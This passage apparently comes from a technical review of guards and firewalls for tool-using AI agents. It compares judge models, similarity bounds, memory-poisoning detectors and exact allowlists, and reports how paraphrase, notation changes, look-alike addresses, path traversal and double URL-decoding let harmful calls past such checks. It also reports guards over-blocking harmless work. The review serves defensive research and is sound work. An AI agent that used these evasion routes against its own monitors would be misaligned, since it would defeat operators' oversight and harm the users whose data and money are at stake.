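The comparison depends on the quality of the rules, and Son both wrote them and labelled the calls. An operator with exact lists of permitted files and addresses might have caught far more than ten calls. The model also missed some obvious damage, such as a command that hid every file on a website by renaming it. Its low number of false alarms may not hold in other settings. In a separate test on chat prompts, the same model, asked to answer yes or no, wrongly flagged 86.4% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that tests for excessive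 caution.

Son's question to the model leaves out the user's request, so the ablation can't show whether comparing a call with the request helps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) came closer to testing this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as a guard on each of 1,220 recorded AgentDojo steps, three times with the user's request and three times without it, and all 3,660 pairs of verdicts agreed. The history of each run evidently contained everything the guard used, so this benchmark can't show the value of reading the request.

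*TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), a companion study by the same two researchers, found that showing Gemini the user's request helped somewhat on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which that request is often malicious. Gemini caught 83% of unsafe steps with the request and 76% without it, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. But spotting a malicious request is a different task from checking that a refund fits a ticket, so the best argument for a judge still rests more on logic than on measurement.

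### Paraphrases that flip a label

The most detailed study of paraphrase and guards concerns chat, not tool calls. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Each guard gives a chatbot's reply a score from 0 to 1 and labels it safe from 0.5 upwards. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. (The second sentence does also imply that the conversation was unsafe.)

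A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote several paraphrases of each reply. The same model then discarded those that it judged to have a different meaning. The label flip rate is the share of original replies for which at least one remaining paraphrase got the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos report it by the score of the original:

| Score of the original reply | Label flip rate, lowest to highest of six guards |
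|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 35.7% to 75.0% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 23.6% to 83.3% |
| 0.75 and above (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.80% |

Since one flip is enough, the rate rises with the number of paraphrases per reply, just as an evasion rate per target rises with the number of variants. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, the rate for the same guard would be 23% with five paraphrases per reply and 54% with 15. Rates from studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not directly comparable.

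The high rates also seem to come from very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos give no counts for the bands, but among replies that scored below 0.5, all six guards' flip rates match fractions with denominators of 59 or less, such as 13/22 for the larger LLaMA Guard's 59.09%. Only about one in nine two-decimal percentages matches such a fraction, which suggests that each group held at most a few dozen replies. If the fraction really was 13 out of 22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 79%. The confidently safe band is much bigger, at least for the larger Granite Guardian, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies.

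Some flips may reflect a real change of meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough to count as paraphrases. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the paraphrases. In one of their examples, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. Under the second instruction, anyone with permission can still enter, so a different label isn't obviously a mistake.

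For a firewall, the direction of a flip matters more than the number of flips. A flip from unsafe to safe could be an evasion, while one from safe to unsafe would block something harmless. With a cutoff of 0.5, 59% to 80% of the replies that a guard labelled unsafe had a paraphrase that it labelled safe, and 0.5% to 4.3% of those it labelled safe had one that it labelled unsafe. The first range is a reason for caution about judged bounds, but it isn't an evasion rate, because the guard can be wrong about the original and right about the paraphrase.

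### Training a guard on its own paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all the paraphrases of a reply the same score. This needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's existing scores:

1. The guard scores every paraphrase in the set.
2. The training program converts each score $p$ to log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
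3. It checks whether the log-odds have a long tail on one side. It uses Bowley's measure of skewness, which depends only on the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ (the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the sorted list):

$$\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

4. It sets the target $\hat p$. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few are much lower, it is the 75th. For a roughly even spread it is about the 40th, slightly towards the unsafe end.
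5. It adjusts a small set of added weights in the guard to reduce the L1 loss, the average distance between the scores and the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

If five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, the skewness of their log-odds is about 0.79. This indicates a long tail on the high side, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35. Training then lowers the two high scores.

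The mean of the same five scores is 0.55, so a guard trained towards the mean would learn to label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. If that happens in enough sets, the guard will label nearly everything safe, and a guard that always gives the same answer has a label flip rate of zero. Something similar happened in the experiment. Training on the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but some of the guards no longer put any reply in the confidently unsafe band, and accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled replies.

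The skew-based target avoids this particular problem, but it still follows the majority of the guard's scores. With scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the target is 0.65, so training pushes the guard to classify all five paraphrases as safe, even if the reply was harmful and the two low scores were correct.

With the skew-based target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. Both ShieldGemma models still labelled fewer than half of the replies correctly, so steadier verdicts from them are of little use.

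The average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. That average gives the three bands equal weight, even though one may hold a few dozen replies and another well over a thousand. The split at 0.5 is more informative:

| Guard | Unsafe to safe, before | After | Safe to unsafe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
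| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Flips towards "safe", the direction that matters for evasion, became rarer in all six guards. Flips towards "unsafe" became more common in five of them. Safe replies probably far outnumber unsafe ones in this data, so the total number of replies with a flip may well have risen.

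Pinneri and Louizos then tried Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate styles, which the training had not included. The flip rate fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of six guards and three bands. Three of the four increases were in the confidently safe band. The largest increase was in the bigger Granite Guardian, from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Flip rates within a band can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard way of making a model less overconfident, divides every score's log-odds by a constant, which can't move a score across 0.5. Yet when the researchers applied it to the larger ShieldGemma with a constant of 5, the flip rate in the ambiguous band dropped from 50% to 3%. The scaling moved every original score between about 0.004 and 0.996 into that band, filling it with replies whose paraphrases had never flipped. Comparisons between judges should therefore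 use flip rates at the threshold the firewall will apply.

### The same request in other words

Guards that judge tool calls seem steadier under plain rewording. For their language study, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took the 1,220 AgentDojo steps, which come from 58 user instructions, and varied the instruction while keeping the call, history and correct label the same. They reworded each instruction in English in six ways, including typing errors, a terse style and a human-written paraphrase, and translated it into five languages.

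Some guards change their verdicts even when nothing meaningful has changed. The researchers measured this with a placebo that altered only spaces, and subtracted the result:

$$\text{adjusted flip rate} = \text{flip rate after rewording} - \text{flip rate after placebo}$$

The correction can be large. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts because of the spaces or its own randomness.

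Across 19 guards, English rewording moved no general-purpose model by more than 1.4 points above its placebo. ShieldAgent, a model built to judge agents, was the most sensitive, at 3.5 points. Only gpt-oss-120b caught significantly fewer attacks under any English style, and the loss was 1.3 points.

Translation had a larger effect, mainly on small and specialised guards. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of attacks in English, and 7.4 percentage points fewer in Amharic. The changes were also concentrated in particular requests, and with one hotel request in Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to 92%. Such a failure would stop one customer's task almost completely, but an average over all the instructions hides it.

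Borderline cases may be less stable than these averages suggest. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models labelled rules by whether an automatic checker could verify them, then labelled reworded versions of the same rules. When the rewording followed fixed templates, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of the borderline rules and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o changed its label for 44% and 7%. These labels aren't verdicts on tool calls, but a shop would also have many borderline cases, such as a goodwill voucher the customer hasn't strictly earned.

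### The same action in another notation

In ToolRosetta, the researchers left the request alone and rewrote the call. Benchmarks usually present a call as a tool name with its values in JSON, a standard data format. Many coding agents instead write a line of Python or a shell command, the kind of text a person types into a terminal. The shop's refund could arrive in either form:

- `issue_refund(amount=35, currency="GBP", reason="cracked lid")`
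- `issue_refund --amount 35 --currency GBP --reason 'cracked lid'`

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a program to convert each recorded call to a different notation, then parsed the result back and checked that it gave the same tool and values. Another version described the call in an English sentence that contained every value word for word. They never ran the calls, but every version would have had the same effect, so a different verdict could come only from the notation or from noise.

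The study used two placebos to measure noise. One added a space at the end of the call. The other left the call unchanged but added a Python tool to the list of available tools, as the Python version did. The study covers 11 guards, including a control version of Gemini that didn't receive the user's request.

On AgentDojo, which has 868 benign steps and 352 unsafe ones, the shell form had these effects:

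| Guard | Benign steps blocked in JSON | Change in shell form (points) | Benign steps newly blocked | Unsafe steps newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 411 | 3 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 259 | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 268 | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 196 | 3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

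The first five are specialised guards, and four of them became far more likely to block benign steps. AgentDoG went from blocking 63% of benign steps to about 93%, which would make an agent almost useless. The error rates of the two frontier models, Claude and Gemini, changed by no more than 3.4 points on either benchmark.

Nearly all of the change was over-blocking. The four unstable guards each newly missed zero to three of the 352 unsafe steps, and three of them caught significantly more attacks than before. But TS-Guard's balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829, because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches. An attacker would gain little against these guards by persuading the agent to write shell commands, but a shop that switched to a coding agent could find legitimate refunds repeatedly blocked.

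Three of the four unstable guards (all but TS-Guard) were designed to judge plans or whole runs and started from weak results, so the size of their shifts may not indicate much about guards built for single calls. Of the two guards built for single calls, only StepGuard was stable. Zheng and colleagues trained it on sets of runs that share the same history but continue with a safe or an unsafe action, which could have taught it to attend to the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested only five specialised guards, though, so they can't tell which property explains the difference in stability.

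The prose version had the smallest effect. All seven guards that could process it stayed within 3 points of their placebo. The other four need a tool name and a set of values as separate fields, so they rejected it.

The prose version is the closest to a paraphrase, but it leaves the harmful value unchanged, as does the study of reworded requests. Neither experiment therefore measures how often a judge would accept a fraudulent refund reason that an attacker had reworded. The chat results suggest that some guards would be vulnerable. The stability of the frontier models is encouraging, but it does not prove that they would resist this attack.

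The agent's stated reasoning had more influence than the prose form. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted the short statement of reasoning before each call, Claude's false alarms on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points with no loss of detection. The reasoning in those runs often repeated the injected instruction, which apparently made harmless steps look suspicious. But two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 3.5, blocked more harmless steps without the reasoning. Deleting it cut Gemini's detection on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when Gemini was not given the request, but did not reduce detection when it was. A judge that has the request may therefore not need the agent's reasoning, which injected text can influence. This supports withholding the reasoning, but the comparison with and without the request covers only one model.

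### A parser in front of the guard

A parser of about 40 lines fixes the problem for the Python and shell versions. It extracts the tool name and values from the command and writes them as JSON before the call reaches the guard. The guard then receives the same input as it would from the original call, so it returns the same verdict, apart from any randomness of its own. This removes the shift of 21 to 47 points.

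Parsing works here because a program generated the rewritten calls from single JSON calls in one fixed style, which the parser can reverse. Code written by a real agent can be much harder to reverse. A script might calculate the refund from a file, repeat it for every customer in a list, or download another script and run it. The text of such a script doesn't contain one call with known values that a parser could pass on. The parser also can't reverse the prose version.

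The shop could allow only commands that parse into a single known call. That keeps the benefit of the parser, but the agent can then do little more in code than it could in JSON. The parser also has to convert the amount to a number, since a shell command passes 35 as text.

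## Making similarity bounds stricter

A similarity bound is much faster than a judge, which is a reason to keep the bound and try to make it stricter if it already stops enough attacks.

In Dang's tool-poisoning test, 68.3% of attacks succeeded with no firewall, 18.5% with Praetor's embedding check off, and 3.0% with it on. The check stopped about five in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without it, Praetor let through more attacks than Aegis, which let through 6.0%.

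These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and nobody had reworded them to get past the bound. The result shows that the check is good at stopping harmful values that look unlike the recorded ones. Dang doesn't report how many harmless tasks would have failed with the check off, so we don't know how many failures the check itself caused.

### What the tolerance costs

Praetor's slack of 0.05 leaves customers room to phrase things in new ways. Even so, the benign task failure rate was as high as 4.2% when Dang put paraphrases into 10% to 50% of the test traces.

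It isn't clear whether to compare the 4.2% with a baseline failure rate of 2.0% or 0.2%. Dang reports it straight after the results for 5,000 recorded traces, where the failure rate without paraphrases was 0.2%. Paraphrasing may therefore have roughly doubled the failure rate or multiplied it by 21. If the 4.2% maximum occurred when half the traces contained paraphrases, the failure rate among those traces was 6.4% with the 2.0% baseline or 8.2% with the 0.2% baseline.

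A smaller slack would block more honest customers, and a larger one would admit more harmful texts that resemble honest customers' texts. Dang calls the value of 0.05 "tuned" but gives no results for other values, so an operator can't tell from the paper how many more honest customers a stricter setting would block.

### A smaller radius

Suppose five harmless refund reasons lie at distances of 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15 from the centroid, and a harmful one lies at 0.10. Praetor would set R at 0.20. The shop could try smaller values:

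| R | Harmless reasons accepted | Harmful reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 of 5 | accepted |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 | accepted |
| 0.12 | 4 of 5 | accepted |
| 0.09 | 3 of 5 | blocked |

R has to be below 0.10 to block the harmful reason, but that also blocks the two harmless reasons at 0.12 and 0.15, so no radius accepts all five harmless reasons and blocks the harmful one.

Tests of Gowda's memory detector, MEMSAD, show the same trade-off. MEMSAD flags notes with high similarity, so a lower threshold is stricter. In a memory of 200 notes, the default threshold caught all the notes planted by the MINJA attack and 40% of those planted by InjecMEM, with no false alarms. The strictest threshold tested caught 80% of InjecMEM's notes but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. The detection rates move in steps of 20 points and the false-alarm rates in steps of 5, so they are probably based on about five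 planted notes and 20 harmless ones.

A strict threshold also needs representative data. When Gowda set MEMSAD's threshold using random queries instead of queries from the right subject area, MEMSAD flagged 95% of harmless notes. Praetor records in a closed test environment, which keeps attackers out, but the recordings may not reflect how real customers write.

Even a very strict cutoff may not guarantee a correct match. *KGCache* (2026) describes a system that stores facts retrieved for one question and reuses them for similar questions. On one of its two question sets, the reused facts differed from the correct ones at every cutoff that produced any matches. These mismatches did little harm, since answer quality stayed within 1.2 points of a system without the cache, but a slightly wrong e-mail address could do much more harm.

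### Several small clusters

A single cone around one centroid covers a lot of space that contains no recorded texts. If half the shop's refund reasons concern damage and the other half late delivery, the centroid lies between the two groups. A harmful text near that centroid can pass even if it is far from every recorded reason.

The firewall could instead keep several centroids, each with its own small radius, or draw a small cone around every recorded text. Cones with a radius of 0.05 would block the harmful reason at 0.10 from the common centroid if its nearest recorded neighbour is 0.12 away, but would let it through if that neighbour is 0.03 away.

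Cones small enough to block close neighbours would leave little room for honest rewording. The radius would have to be below 0.039 to catch Frias's reversed drug instruction, and the cache in TweakLLM missed most reusable answers at a distance cutoff of 0.03. The two distances aren't strictly comparable because the encoders differ, but a shop that set its cones this small would probably block many honest customers.

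*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) notes that recent work on caches gives each stored prompt its own threshold, because a fixed one doesn't guarantee correct matches. Such thresholds would be hard to set in a firewall. Harmless recordings show how far honest customers stray from a given text, but they contain no similar harmful examples to show where the limit should be. Each cone also needs enough recordings of its own, and Praetor already splits its data among hundreds of steps.

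### A larger encoder

The second encoder in Dang's synonym test, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces vectors of 768 numbers instead of 384 but lowered the evasion rate only from 18% to 16.5%. If each rate came from 500 independent variants, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to +6 percentage points. Dang concludes that the weakness doesn't depend on which encoder is used, but two encoders from the same software library are too few to establish that.

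Gowda tested MEMSAD with six encoders, including these two, on five planted notes per attack. With either of these two, MEMSAD caught two of InjecMEM's five notes. It caught all five with E5-Base and none with a paraphrase-trained version of MiniLM, so the choice of encoder can matter. With BGE-Large, the largest encoder, it caught four but also flagged 9% to 14% of harmless notes. Raising the threshold removed those false alarms but reduced the number of planted notes caught to three.

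A firewall operator can't use these results to choose an encoder, because MEMSAD checks for high similarity and a firewall checks for low similarity. An encoder could be good at one and poor at the other.

Overall ranking scores can also mislead. With the larger MPNet encoder instead of MiniLM, the chance that MEMSAD ranked an InjecMEM note above a harmless one rose from 0.816 to 0.886, but MEMSAD caught the same number of InjecMEM notes at its threshold. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* points out that a ranking score doesn't show whether a usable cutoff could separate the scores.

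A new encoder also changes the scale of the distances. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared 100,000 queries under two encoders. The median distance from a query to its nearest neighbour was about 0.45 with MiniLM and 0.15 with gte-base. Praetor's slack of 0.05 is a ninth of the MiniLM median but a third of the gte-base median. Praetor has to re-embed its recordings after a change of encoder, which updates the centroids and recorded distances but leaves the slack at 0.05. Dang doesn't mention adjusting the slack for the second encoder.

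Combining encoders is another option, and Dang suggests something similar as future work. In *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025), a combined encoder separated duplicate questions from different ones with little overlap at a cutoff of 0.80. *LaCache* (2026) found a clear gap between 500 pairs of paraphrases and 500 random pairs. But random pairs are easy to tell apart from paraphrases, and neither test includes the hard case for a firewall, where someone chooses a harmful text because it resembles a harmless one.

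### Checking the characters as well

Replacing a word with a synonym hardly changes a text's embedding, but it does change the spelling. Gowda's extended detector, MEMSAD+, therefore counts short runs of characters in each note and compares their frequencies with those in harmless notes. The comparison uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. MEMSAD+ flags a note if either the embedding score or the character score is suspicious.

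After synonym swaps, MEMSAD caught none of InjecMEM's notes and MEMSAD+ caught 40%. With the original wording, MEMSAD caught 20% and MEMSAD+ caught 60%. Detection didn't change for the other two attacks, including MINJA, where a fifth of the reworded notes still got through. Gowda gives no false-alarm rate for MEMSAD+, but it can't be lower than MEMSAD's at the same embedding threshold, because the second test can only flag more notes.

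Gowda's theory offers less support than the measurements do. If $D(c)$ is the character score of a note, $c'$ is the note after $r$ swaps, and $\delta$ is the most that one swap can change the score, then

$$D(c') \ge D(c) - r\delta$$

Gowda argues that $\delta$ is large for typical synonyms, so the character score detects swaps that the embedding misses. But a large $\delta$ weakens this guarantee, since it allows the score to fall further. The inequality doesn't rule out swaps that make a planted note's spelling look *more* ordinary.

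A firewall would have to reverse the rule and accept a text only if both its embedding and its spelling resemble the recordings. That could work badly for the shop, because a character check would be more likely to stop the honest customer than the false address. Of the 28 three-character sequences in "the lid was cracked on arrival", only 14 also occur in "kettle arrived with a cracked lid". Of the 26 in the stranger's address, `claims@kettlecourier.example`, 24 also occur in the courier's real one.

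### Comparing parts of a text

An attacker can also hide harmful content in an otherwise ordinary message, as in the poisoned cache entries that Zhang and colleagues studied. Their defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether what remains is closer to the new user's question. If $k$ is the stored question, $q$ the new one and $s$ a shortened version of $k$, the deletion gain is

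$$\max_s \cos(E(s),E(q)) - \cos(E(k),E(q))$$

Deleting part of an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar, so its gain is around zero or negative, while deleting an attacker's addition usually makes the remaining text more similar. The search doesn't have to find the exact boundary of the addition. If the attacker's rewrite alone scores 0.08 higher than the full text, any shortened version whose normalised embedding is within 0.03 of the rewrite's still gains at least 0.05.

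Some harmless additions, such as "please answer briefly", also produce a gain. A second check therefore looks for signs that the deleted words influenced the stored answer, and the cache rejects the match only if both checks raise an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack. Attackers who knew about the defence could blend the addition into the rewrite, but entries that escaped this way rarely produced the malicious answer.

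This is a real improvement, and it still relies on comparing embeddings. A firewall could try something like it on e-mail bodies by comparing each shortened version with the centroid, but it would face two obstacles. A cache can embed the shortened versions when it stores the question, whereas a firewall would have to embed them when the agent makes the call, because it hasn't seen the text before. A ten-sentence e-mail has 54 shorter runs of consecutive sentences, which would take about 86 milliseconds to embed one by one at Praetor's speed. The firewall also has no stored answer for the second check, so a harmless sentence about one customer's unusual order could raise an alarm.

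Deletion doesn't help when the harm lies in a changed word. Once "withhold" has become "administer", there is no added passage to remove.

### Certificates against word substitution

None of these changes guarantees anything about untested wordings. A ten-word refund reason with five interchangeable words in each position has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million. A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives all of them the same label.

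Two 2019 papers introduced this approach for text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* dealt with swapped words, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* dealt with swapped characters or synonyms. Both used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of numbers through a neural network instead of a single number.

Suppose a tiny classifier represents "broken", "cracked" and "smashed" as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The interval for that position in the sentence is 0.7 to 0.9. If the next layer doubles the number and subtracts one, the interval becomes 0.4 to 0.8. If the classifier allows every text with a result above zero, this single calculation proves that it allows all three words.

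The intervals can be much wider than the real range of results, because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. If another layer subtracted that result from itself, the answer would be zero for every word, but interval arithmetic would give −0.4 to 0.4. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* showed that training a network to keep its intervals narrow helps. The errors still build up in deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

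Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. As *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains, such methods can work with any architecture. The program makes many random variants of a text by swapping words for similar ones, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier and $T(w)$ a random variant of the text $w$, the smoothed classifier is

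$$g(w) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(T(w)) = c\big)$$

The proof works because two texts with similar words produce many of the same variants. Suppose the variant distributions of a refund reason and any permitted rewording overlap by at least 70%. The share of variants that the classifier allows can then differ by at most 30 percentage points between the two. If it allows 90% of the original's variants, it must allow at least 60% of the rewording's, so the majority verdict is the same.

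A program can only estimate these shares by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Sampling is also slow for a firewall, since embedding 1,000 variants one after another would take about 1.6 seconds per refund reason.

Smoothing can make the classifier less accurate too. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an early smoothing method, gained some robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. The paper's explanation is that SAFER's word lists connect many words with unrelated meanings. The paper's own method reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp business reviews.

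More recent work applies smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and replaces them with similar ones, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) covers text classification and text safety. There seems to be no published certificate for a firewall's parameter bounds.

### Why the same verdict can still be wrong

Let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted rewordings of a text $x$. A certificate for $x$ states that

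$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

This would help a judged bound whose verdict changes with the wording, for the same reason as consistency training. It would also help a similarity bound against an attacker who starts with a blocked text and looks for a synonym that passes. If Dang's 18% consists of texts found this way, certificates for the blocked originals would prevent those evasions, provided every swap was on the permitted list.

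But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the verdict on $x$ is correct. If the bound accepts a harmful text, the certificate guarantees that it also accepts every permitted rewording. The certificate also can't separate a harmless text from a harmful neighbour. It doesn't cover a neighbour outside $S(x)$, and if a careless synonym list puts the neighbour inside $S(x)$, a certified bound that accepts the harmless text must accept the harmful one too.

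Training for steadier verdicts can even make this worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used SAFER to train the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one attack on the trained models, they swapped words for synonyms to try to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. In the other, they swapped a single word for an antonym to try to change the correct answer without changing the model's.

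| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the models' predictions much more stable when words were replaced with synonyms, but it also made the models more likely to miss a change that reversed a sentence's meaning. Accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. In an example from a related task, a BERT model with ordinary training classified a question about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems as a duplicate of one about their difference, with 97.6% confidence.

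The balanced version trains the model to place synonyms close to the original text and antonyms further away. It cut the success of antonym attacks by about 40% compared with ordinary training, but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. An operator could try training a firewall's encoder the same way on pairs such as "refund approved" and "refund refused".

That training needs examples of harmful values that closely resemble harmless ones, and harmless recordings don't contain them. A dictionary can supply opposites for ordinary words, but not altered e-mail addresses, such as one with a missing hyphen.

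## Exact values, canonical forms and the origin of a value

An exact comparison catches the missing hyphen because `claims@kettlecourier.example` and `claims@kettle-courier.example` are different strings. The firewall needs something to compare against, either a list of permitted values or, where nobody can write that list in advance, a value that the user or a trusted record has supplied. In both cases it also has to recognise different spellings of the same value, or it will block harmless calls.

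### Exact lists for sensitive parameters

Praetor's override replaces the similarity bound with an exact list when a text parameter's name matches a pattern, such as ending in `_path` or `_query`. In Dang's synonym test, this override cut the evasion rate from 18% to 0.4%. If the test used the same 500 variants, 2 evaded the limit instead of 90.

Most of that improvement comes from exact matching, because a synonym swap changes the string, and the new string fails unless it matches another recorded value. The 0.4% therefore mainly shows that nearly all the variants that used to pass were in parameters the patterns covered. It doesn't measure how well an ordinary operator would choose the patterns, because Dang assumes a "theoretically complete", hand-maintained list.

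Dang adds that the evasion rate stays at 18% if the list is incomplete. As an average, that can't be right. If the patterns cover a share $c$ of the attacked parameters, and the variants are spread evenly over them, the rate is

$$0.4\% \times c + 18\% \times (1-c)$$

With 90% coverage, this is about 2.2% if attempts are spread evenly, but an attacker has no reason to spread them that way. An attacker who finds an uncovered parameter that can be used to do the intended harm still faces a bound that accepts 18% of variants, so Dang's figure applies to attackers who can choose which parameter to target.

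Parameter names don't reliably show which parameters are sensitive. The pattern `*_path` matches `file_path` but not `filepath` or `destination`, and neither of Dang's two example patterns matches `to`, the shop's most dangerous text parameter. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, had a similar problem when they sorted recorded tool calls by name. Their rules checked for an approval before each risky action, but "ack", one of the name fragments they used to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for Slack, the workplace messaging service. After they corrected this and a related error, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

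A safer default is to require an exact match for every text parameter unless someone has marked it as free text. If the operator forgets to mark a parameter, the firewall blocks harmless calls, which the shop will soon notice. Under Praetor's default, the same oversight lets harmful calls through, and nobody may notice.

Exact lists suit values that rarely change, such as the courier's address or the folder for shipping labels. They don't suit customers' addresses, because they would block every new customer's address. They would also block a database query each time it contained a new order number, but the shop can prevent this by fixing the text of the query and making the order number a separate parameter. Dang doesn't report how many harmless tasks fail because of the override.

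### Keeping the lists current

In Dang's test, replacing a random 20% of an agent's tools while keeping the old profile raised the failure rate on harmless tasks from 2.0% to 24.0%. Human reviewers then approved 350 sequences of calls, and one update to the profile lowered the rate to 3.8%. Dang estimates the review work at 8.75 hours, or 1.5 minutes per approval. For an agent with 15 tools, that would be nearly three hours for each new tool.

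These figures cover the whole learned profile, so they overstate the upkeep of an exact list. A call to a new tool fails whatever its values are, because the map of permitted steps doesn't include it. If the shop only changes courier, it has to approve one new address. The agent can't use that address until Praetor adds approved calls at the next scheduled update, for example overnight.

After a mistaken approval, the firewall will accept the same value every time. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, point out that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and a missing hyphen is easy to overlook in a minute and a half. Dang suggests that a language model could group the blocked calls and summarise them for the reviewer. That would save time, but a summary might describe the stranger's address as the courier's. The reviewer needs to see the exact value, preferably beside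 the closest entry on the list, with the differing characters marked.

### One spelling for each value

An exact list also blocks harmless calls when the agent writes a permitted value in an unexpected way. The remedy, as for amounts written as text, is to convert both the value and the list to a canonical form before comparing them. The difficulty is to merge the spellings that mean the same thing to the tool and no others:

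| Kind of value | Same value, so merge | Different values, so keep apart |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `labels/0412.pdf` and `labels/./0412.pdf` | `labels/0412.pdf` and `labels-old/0412.pdf` |
| E-mail domain | `Kettle-Courier.example` and `kettle-courier.example` | `kettle-courier.example` and `kettlecourier.example` |
| Letter | "é" as one character, and "e" followed by a separate accent | the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it |

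If the conversion merges too little, the firewall blocks a harmless spelling. Merging too much is worse. A program that stripped the punctuation from addresses would make the stranger's domain equal to the courier's. Let $c(x)$ be the canonical form of a value $x$. The condition for safety is

$$c(x)=c(y)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{effect}(x)=\text{effect}(y)$$

The firewall can't always tell from the text alone whether two spellings have the same effect. Some e-mail providers ignore dots before the @ sign, while others deliver mail for the dotted and undotted spellings to different people. Conversion to a canonical form therefore has to follow the rules of the receiving system.

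The firewall and the tool also have to interpret the value in the same way. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a path that starts with `labels/` can still lead to a file outside that folder. If the firewall checks only the start of the path, the tool can open that file. Web addresses have a similar problem with encoded characters. `%25` stands for a percent sign, so `%2520` becomes `%20` when decoded once and a space when decoded twice. A firewall that decodes once can therefore approve a different value from the one used by a tool that decodes twice.

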